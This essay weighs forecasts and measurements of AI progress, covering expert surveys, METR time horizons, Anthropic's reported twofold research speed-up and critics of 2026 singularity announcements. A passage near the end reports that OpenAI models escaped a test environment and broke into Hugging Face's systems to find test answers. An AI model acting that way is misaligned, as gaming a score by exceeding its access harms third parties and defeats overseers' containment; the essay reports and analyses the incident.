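In September 2026, AI Impacts published its fourth survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

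The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, which doesn't fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. However, 18 years is within the range of 16 to 25 years where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier predictions. If a survey in 2034 gives 2052, the wait will still be 18 years, which would fit the joke.

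The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Its latest published dates for AGI come from answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

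The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines can easily omit this condition, and readers would probably remember just the 2050 date. Multiplying the experts' 50% chance by 2050 by 80% gives an overall chance of 40%. Experts also put the 75% point at 2065 under the same condition, which gives an overall chance of 60% by then. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives an overall 50% chance by about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median. This figure is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

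Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, expect earlier dates. Since 2023 their median date for the first general AI system has mostly been in the early 2030s. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those set in job interviews.

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Even chance by |
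|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | A product better than most professionals at desk work, as most panelists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
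| Metaculus users | Continuously | One system that passes four tests | Early 2030s |

These dates refer to different milestones. The AI Impacts definition includes physical work, from plumbing to surgery, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher price, so it should be easier to meet, yet the panel gave a later date. The requirement that most panelists agree may explain some of the gap. Differences in who answered and how they were asked must also explain some of it.

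Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked experts what share of panelists would say that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 was the closest match. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that figure on his technology blog. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slower would also have answered 23% if they expected that share of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

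Most respondents expect a long wait between human-level AI and superintelligence, so none of the dates is a date for a singularity. The 2023 medians put even odds on human-level AI by 2047 and a 60% chance on vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of it. Together, they imply at least a 30% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077. That is a substantial probability, but 2077 is 32 years after Kurzweil's date.

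The panel did answer one question closer to the subject, about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups considered level 8 the most likely, at about 35%. Someone who expects level 8 is predicting very great change, but not change beyond human understanding.

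### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts has always asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
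|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for automating all tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than humans and then leave it unused for several generations.

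AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the difference but suggests several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they didn't consider when asked about tasks. They may also have thought about adoption, despite the instructions.

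Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2061, which must include AI research. But when the survey asked about the occupation "AI researcher", the median answer was 80 years for respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The earliest of these dates is 2096. Good's loop starts when machines take over this work, so the change of wording moves its start by at least 35 years.

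The form of the answer also affects the forecast. One group names the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other gets fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gives a probability for each. The form shouldn't matter, because both groups are describing points on the same curve, but in 2023 the first group put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence in 2040 and the second put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both groups equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

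To turn the answers into one date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A margin of error based only on the number of respondents would therefore make the 2042 date look far more precise than it is.

The change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts used almost the same questions each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer. Even the answer format that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 for the combined forecast in 2022. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Researchers did come to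 expect human-level AI sooner, though the surveys can't establish when they expect it.

### Who counts as an expert

An earlier, much-quoted poll shows how much forecasts depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, judged by citations. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Researchers in that field also expected AI soonest in Armstrong's figures.

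In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 senior researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said in more than 25 years or never. These results conflict less with Müller and Bostrom's than Etzioni implied by presenting them as a correction, since superintelligence could arrive before 2080 and still have been more than 25 years away in 2016.

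Even AI experts may not be good at predicting AI. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge this, saying they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents and citing Tetlock's finding that experts often predict badly. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents' citation counts and seniority made no clear difference to the dates they predicted, but where they had been undergraduates made a large difference. Those from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. That gap is hard to explain if knowledge of AI determined the answers.

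Grace and colleagues gave two reasons to take the forecasts seriously despite this. Long-run progress in many technologies has been fairly regular, and specialists know the trends in their field. Averaging many forecasts also removes some individual errors. It doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share, however. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about 2026, but language models could do it about three years earlier. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, which was too early.

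Researchers' interest in AI may bias surveys, whatever their skill at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI researchers have reasons to believe that their work will soon matter enormously, and people who are excited or worried about the future of AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting enthusiasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or nationality less likely, but the people who answered may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

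Self-promotion doesn't seem to explain these results well. Superforecasters, who mostly don't work in AI, gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts on the same panel. The experts were also far more cautious than the heads of leading AI companies, who in 2025 were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, as Wladawsky-Berger notes. In the latest AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

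Researchers may even be biased in the opposite direction. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, they named computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind. People know the hard parts of their own work best, so they may overestimate how much harder it is to automate than other people's work. Such a bias would make the surveys too sceptical about an intelligence explosion, which depends on automating this work.

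The people who know most about that automation are the hardest to survey. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research and programming AI systems for internal use. Academics would then be giving opinions about systems they have never used, while company staff would be better informed but could be biased by the shares they own.

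### What the disagreement means

Defenders of singularity research can point out that disagreement among experts is a sign of an open question, not of pseudoscience, and the surveys support them. Scientists almost unanimously reject astrology and creationism, but only 26% of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 put the intelligence explosion argument in the lowest probability category, which ran up to 20%. Calling the argument pseudoscience would mean saying that a large share of specialists can't recognize pseudoscience in their own field.

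But disagreement doesn't make a forecast scientific either, since theologians also disagree. In a scientific dispute, the two sides can usually identify the evidence they disagree about. A questionnaire that collects only probabilities doesn't show whether the researchers surveyed could do this. When a change in a question's wording shifts the answer by decades, many of them probably had no settled view before the survey.

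Some of the disagreement concerns evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes abilities that appeared suddenly while overall performance was improving steadily. For instance, language models became much better at adding large numbers once prompted to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and don't yet know whether better methods would let them predict one. Forecasters have reason to give a wide range of dates if they think the jumps are common, and to trust the trend if they think the jumps mostly result from how researchers measure ability.

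Experts on the panel still disagreed widely in 2025. The most confident quarter gave a probability of 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30%. At most one of those groups can be well calibrated on such questions. A reader who can't tell which has as much reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a singularity by 2045 as to distrust Pinker's claim that there is not the slightest reason to believe in one.

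## What measurements of AI systems show

Most surveyed experts put human-level AI years or decades away, but in 2026 several people who run AI companies said the singularity had begun or was close.

| Speaker and date | Claim | What the speaker meant by it | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, 20 May | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | A great change lies ahead, and today's AI agents are a dress rehearsal | Runs Google DeepMind |
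| Elon Musk, 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | No definition | Runs SpaceX, which makes the Grok models |
| Sam Altman, 25 July | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | No definition at the time; in an earlier essay, a gradual change as AI takes on more research | Runs OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Jack Clark, 17 October | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up | Co-founded Anthropic, which was also preparing to sell shares |

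Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates the first three remarks. Altman made his on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on Saturday 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) and Küstür's *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (2026). Shivam says Musk endorsed Altman's framing, but Musk's post is dated three days before the episode.

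Hassabis made the most cautious claim about timing, since the word "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. He was less cautious about the size of AI's impact. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports Hassabis's estimate that it could be 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution.

Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without people. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) says that his podcast remark was not a claim to have built AGI. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that OpenAI had indicated it would offer shares later in the year.

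Clark (2026) made the fullest case in a lecture, published in *Import AI 477*, to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. His evidence is that AI systems have supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, that biologists have used them to design viruses from scratch, and that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also quotes Vinge's prediction of much faster progress, but that prediction begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and none of Clark's examples shows that this condition holds. He expects science in general to accelerate "in the coming years". He therefore gives reasons to predict a singularity, but describes it as an arrival rather than a prediction.

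Clark has a clear interest in AI's progress, and he told his readers that he is both describing it and helping to cause it. But commercial interest is a poor guide to what an executive will say. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to most AI developers and profits from excitement about AI. Huang said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, yet The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up".

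On 22 November, four months after his July post, Musk welcomed people to the singularity. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) also reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is evidence against calling current AI "superintelligence", a word that covers nearly all mental work. It is much weaker evidence against Good's mechanism, since a machine that can't drive might still design a better machine. Neither his example nor a correct proof, however remarkable, would show how fast AI research is advancing.

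### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

Shivam reports that this time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in about two years. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a revised doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024, which is growth of about ten times a year.

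A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes when METR first tested it, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A researcher who has to check every result may still save time with an assistant that fails half of its longer tasks. A loop without people would need much higher reliability, or some way for the machines to detect their own mistakes.

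In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, at a time when people especially wanted to know whether progress was speeding up again. A horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and METR can estimate it only if the system fails enough tasks. As models completed most of the longest tasks, the estimate came to depend on a handful of results. Opus 4.5 had already shown signs of this problem, with a central estimate under five hours and a margin of error that extended past 20 hours. New tasks of this length are slow and expensive to produce because a skilled person must spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

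Forecasters have to extend the curve beyond the range where good measurements exist. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark, published a paper with tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings above 16 hours. Starting in spring 2026, five doublings take until autumn 2027 at the faster rate and until spring 2029 at the original one. Both dates assume that the curve continues beyond the well-measured range and that success on test tasks carries over to real projects.

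Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the problem of long tasks by combining scores from many tests. Epoch jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system, so it can compare systems that took different tests. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

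On this index, the best published models began improving faster in 2024 and then continued at a steady pace, including during the months when company heads were announcing a singularity. The scale is a convention, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that intelligence is growing steadily. But anyone who claims that progress is now accelerating has to explain why the index shows no recent acceleration, or find evidence of it in other data.

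The gaps between Anthropic's frontier model releases have shrunk, according to Forbes figures that Shivam reports. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. The next frontier model followed 186 days later, and the one after that 73 days later. In 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. These figures are weak evidence of acceleration because a company can split the same amount of progress into smaller releases and chooses its own version numbers.

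### How much of the research AI does

Tests of AI systems' abilities can't show why progress has sped up, including whether AI caused it. To find out, outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies publish about their own work.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. He warned that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other human had.

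In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they might judge the contributions of similar models too generously. Even for a human rater, what counts as "leading" a piece of work is a matter of judgement. The rise is large enough that something has probably changed, but the 26% figure deserves little trust until someone outside the company repeats the exercise.

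Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how fast research is progressing, and a high share is compatible with a modest speed-up. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because people also use Claude for the other 74%.

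AI systems do best on tasks where success can be scored immediately. In an Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled human. In another experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, where two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says its models still lag well behind people in judging which goals to pursue.

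OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of attempts at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the work.

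OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Although people can misjudge such trades, the answers suggest that the researchers find the agents very useful, but not that the agents could work without them.

### The finding of a twofold speed-up

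Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

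Anthropic then let METR examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It gives METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, as 1.3 to 3.

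METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists other explanations METR considered, including a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

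METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' review, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing for its share sale.

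METR cautioned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

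The report's most striking figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR called this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but readers have to trust METR about the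 evidence they can't see.

There is some reason to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to and free use of their models. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

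The finding should also become easier to test. METR's data include three unreleased models, all better than any released model. If Anthropic releases them or their successors, Epoch can score them on its public index. If the pace of progress has really doubled, Anthropic's scores should then rise much faster, and soon so should the best scores overall. Another gain of 16 points in a year would suggest that the internal index had exaggerated the speed-up, or that Anthropic had mainly been catching up with its competitors.

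### Why fast progress is not yet a loop

If Anthropic's pace of progress did double in October 2025, it might then have stayed at the new level, as it would if the company had adopted a better tool. Or it might keep doubling, as it would in a strong version of Good's loop. Here are the two possibilities, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

| Time since the doubling | The pace doubles once | The pace doubles every year |
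|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 6 | 14 |

The first two possibilities look identical after one year, and METR had only one year of data. In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) describe a third possibility, that one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, might have produced a single jump. Anthropic had suggested this in its own technical reports. METR's later data make it less likely, because progress stayed fast with the models that followed, but that doesn't show that the pace keeps rising.

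Cotra argues that even sustaining twice the earlier pace of progress requires a surprising amount of help from AI. Progress comes from both better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the speed of software progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much work from researchers, because the speed rises with the square root of their work.

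| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The top row shows why large gains for individual researchers can have a barely noticeable effect on a model's test scores. At the lower limit of Kwa's estimate, where coding agents double a researcher's output, total progress rises by only a fifth. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic today needs a speed-up of around ten times, and notes that staff reported 12.

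The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR gave the staff polls almost no weight. Cotra's argument can also be used in reverse. A tenfold speed-up means that a researcher does ten days' work in one, yet OpenAI's agents, though at another company, still fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. A reader who finds the tenfold figure implausible could conclude that total progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, that AI deserves less than 80% of the credit, or that researchers matter more to progress than the simple model assumes.

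In the economists' models, progress accelerates if AI's growing help outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a condition the models express as a ratio. Two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues) summarized it in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They call their numbers a loose first draft, and are least sure how much an increase in a model's abilities speeds up software improvement. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and abilities that help with one kind of algorithm but not the next. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

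Cunningham and colleagues also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies so much. Some people apply it to any feedback from better models to further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement with no human involvement. The process is clearly under way on the broadest definition but has not started on the strictest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition, says "We are not there yet" and adds that such a process is not inevitable. According to the economists' note, Clark also uses the strict definition, so his own company's account of the mechanism gives him little support for announcing the result.

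In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that one has begun. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if AI systems were rapidly getting better at research. He published the essay in September, before OpenAI's October figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which weaken his case that little is happening inside the companies. But neither shows that each improvement is making the next one come faster, so they don't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun.

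### Objections to the announcements

Several researchers told Business Insider that Altman had declared a singularity that has not happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, since Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This objection is strong because it relies on Altman's own timetable. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who is convinced that AI is dangerous, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

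Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. He likened them to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. This limitation may slow self-improvement rather than prevent it, because a company can train its next model on the previous one's output. Bostrom also compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a person can cross without noticing. If he is right, nobody could have observed the crossing, including Altman and Musk.

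In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that someone on an exponential curve always sees a flat past and an impossibly steep future, so the feeling of living at the turning point is no evidence of being there. He is right about the feeling, but measurements can show whether growth is faster than an ordinary exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The doubling time METR measured fell from seven months to three and a half, which bends that line upward.

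Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI. But he considers this nothing new, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. He is right about the history, and it's a good reason not to call every kind of feedback a singularity. But compilers had no part in deciding what to change in the next compiler, and how strong the feedback has become is still an open question that the age of the practice doesn't settle.

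Gary Marcus complained that none of the chief executives had defined what they meant by the singularity. Their statements fail the most basic test of a scientific forecast, since believers and doubters have no agreed way to tell whether the event has happened. Marcus also said that it has not happened "no matter how you slice it", which is too strong because the loosest definitions require only feedback or rapid change. His evidence includes companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Such cases count against an age of abundance, but they are weak evidence about research inside AI companies. He also made a prediction that others can check, that our descendants will not date the singularity to this decade.

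Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence on which most of these claims depend. They argue there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". In their view, it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very poor at others that any child can do. They think people miss this because the systems talk like us, which makes it easy to imagine a mind that is catching up.

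The measurements support the claim that AI abilities are uneven. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% within a single occupation, and any index that reduces them to one number hides much of that variation. The argument from unevenness works well against Chalmers's scale from mouse to human to superintelligence, but less well against Good's mechanism, which, as Chalmers's restatement shows, needs only a growing ability to design better machines.

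The writer James Barrat, the only person in Business Insider's survey of opinion who agreed with Altman, cited a break-in rather than a measurement. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Barrat took this as proof that AI had already slipped from human control. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, pointed out that the models were pursuing the score they were given, not goals they had set themselves. Crowcroft blamed careless isolation of the test. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents are capable and hard to contain, which matters for safety, but a system can escape from a test without being able to improve itself.

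### What to look for next

The claim that AI can speed up AI research has fairly good support from one company. Good's mechanism also requires that speed-up to grow from one generation of AI to the next. It would be evidence of such growth if the pace at Anthropic rose again in 2027, to well beyond twice the old rate, while its chips and staff grew no faster than before. The case would be stronger if other companies showed the same pattern, and if the gains extended to work that isn't scored automatically, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

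If AI led a growing share of research but progress got no faster, that would be evidence against an intelligence explosion. If Claude came to lead 60% or 80% of Anthropic's research and models still improved at about twice the old rate, something AI can't supply, whether chips, data or good ideas, would have to be holding research back. A return to the old rate would be even stronger evidence against an explosion.

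The companies could also run a direct test by giving some research teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with equal shares of the chips, and comparing how much each group improves the next system. Repeating this for several generations would show whether the newer model's advantage is growing. The results would be more informative than counts of merged lines of code, but Anthropic has so far kept this kind of information secret.

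Some people have already put a date on the stronger claim. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year of her November 2026 post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same data as pointing to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, unless the estimates are wrong, a bottleneck appears or people stop it. Both predictions are conditional, but few predictions of a singularity have had such short deadlines.

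## What engineers owe to practical problems

If a runaway could begin within a year or so, as Cotra and Mowshowitz think possible, preparing for it is practical work for the engineers who build AI systems. In 2008 Horgan assumed the reverse. The problems he wanted scientists and engineers to work on instead included nuclear proliferation, poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS. His appeal amounts to this argument:

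1. The world has grave problems now, such as war, poverty, disease and climate change.
2. Engineers can help to solve them.
3. The singularity is a fantasy.
4. Therefore, engineers who spend time on the singularity are failing in their duty.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies the first two premises. The third depends on Horgan's claims about neuroscience, which are a much better objection to uploading than to machine intelligence. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would need a further premise, that time and attention given to the singularity would otherwise go to the grave problems. That isn't always so, since an engineer who spends an evening reading one of Kurzweil's books might otherwise have watched television.

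He also needs to explain why he singles out the singularity. Engineers who design games consoles or advertising software aren't working on famine either, and few people accuse them of neglecting their duty. In 2008 only a handful of people worked full-time on the singularity, so stopping them would have freed few engineers for other problems.

Messerly concedes that bringing about the singularity may not be a top research priority, but he suggests that cracking the neural code might solve most of our other problems. This reply is weak because supporters of almost any ambitious project can promise that its success will make up for neglecting everything else, and because a person with malaria needs a drug this year.

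Belief in the singularity has since drawn engineers into building AI. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and AI companies now employ thousands of engineers. Horgan could fairly ask what else those engineers might be working on, but most of them build products that customers pay for, and many would probably do so even if nobody had predicted a singularity.

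### A limited supply of moral attention

Nordmann argued for the premise that Horgan left out. In his 2008 article, he complained that believers "abduct the moral imagination into a speculative no-man's-land", and that public debate then neglects the problems of technologies already in use. He had made the case at greater length a year earlier in *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), a paper on nanotechnology and human enhancement, where he called ethical concern a scarce resource that people must not waste on incredible futures. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* describes this as a simple point about opportunity cost.

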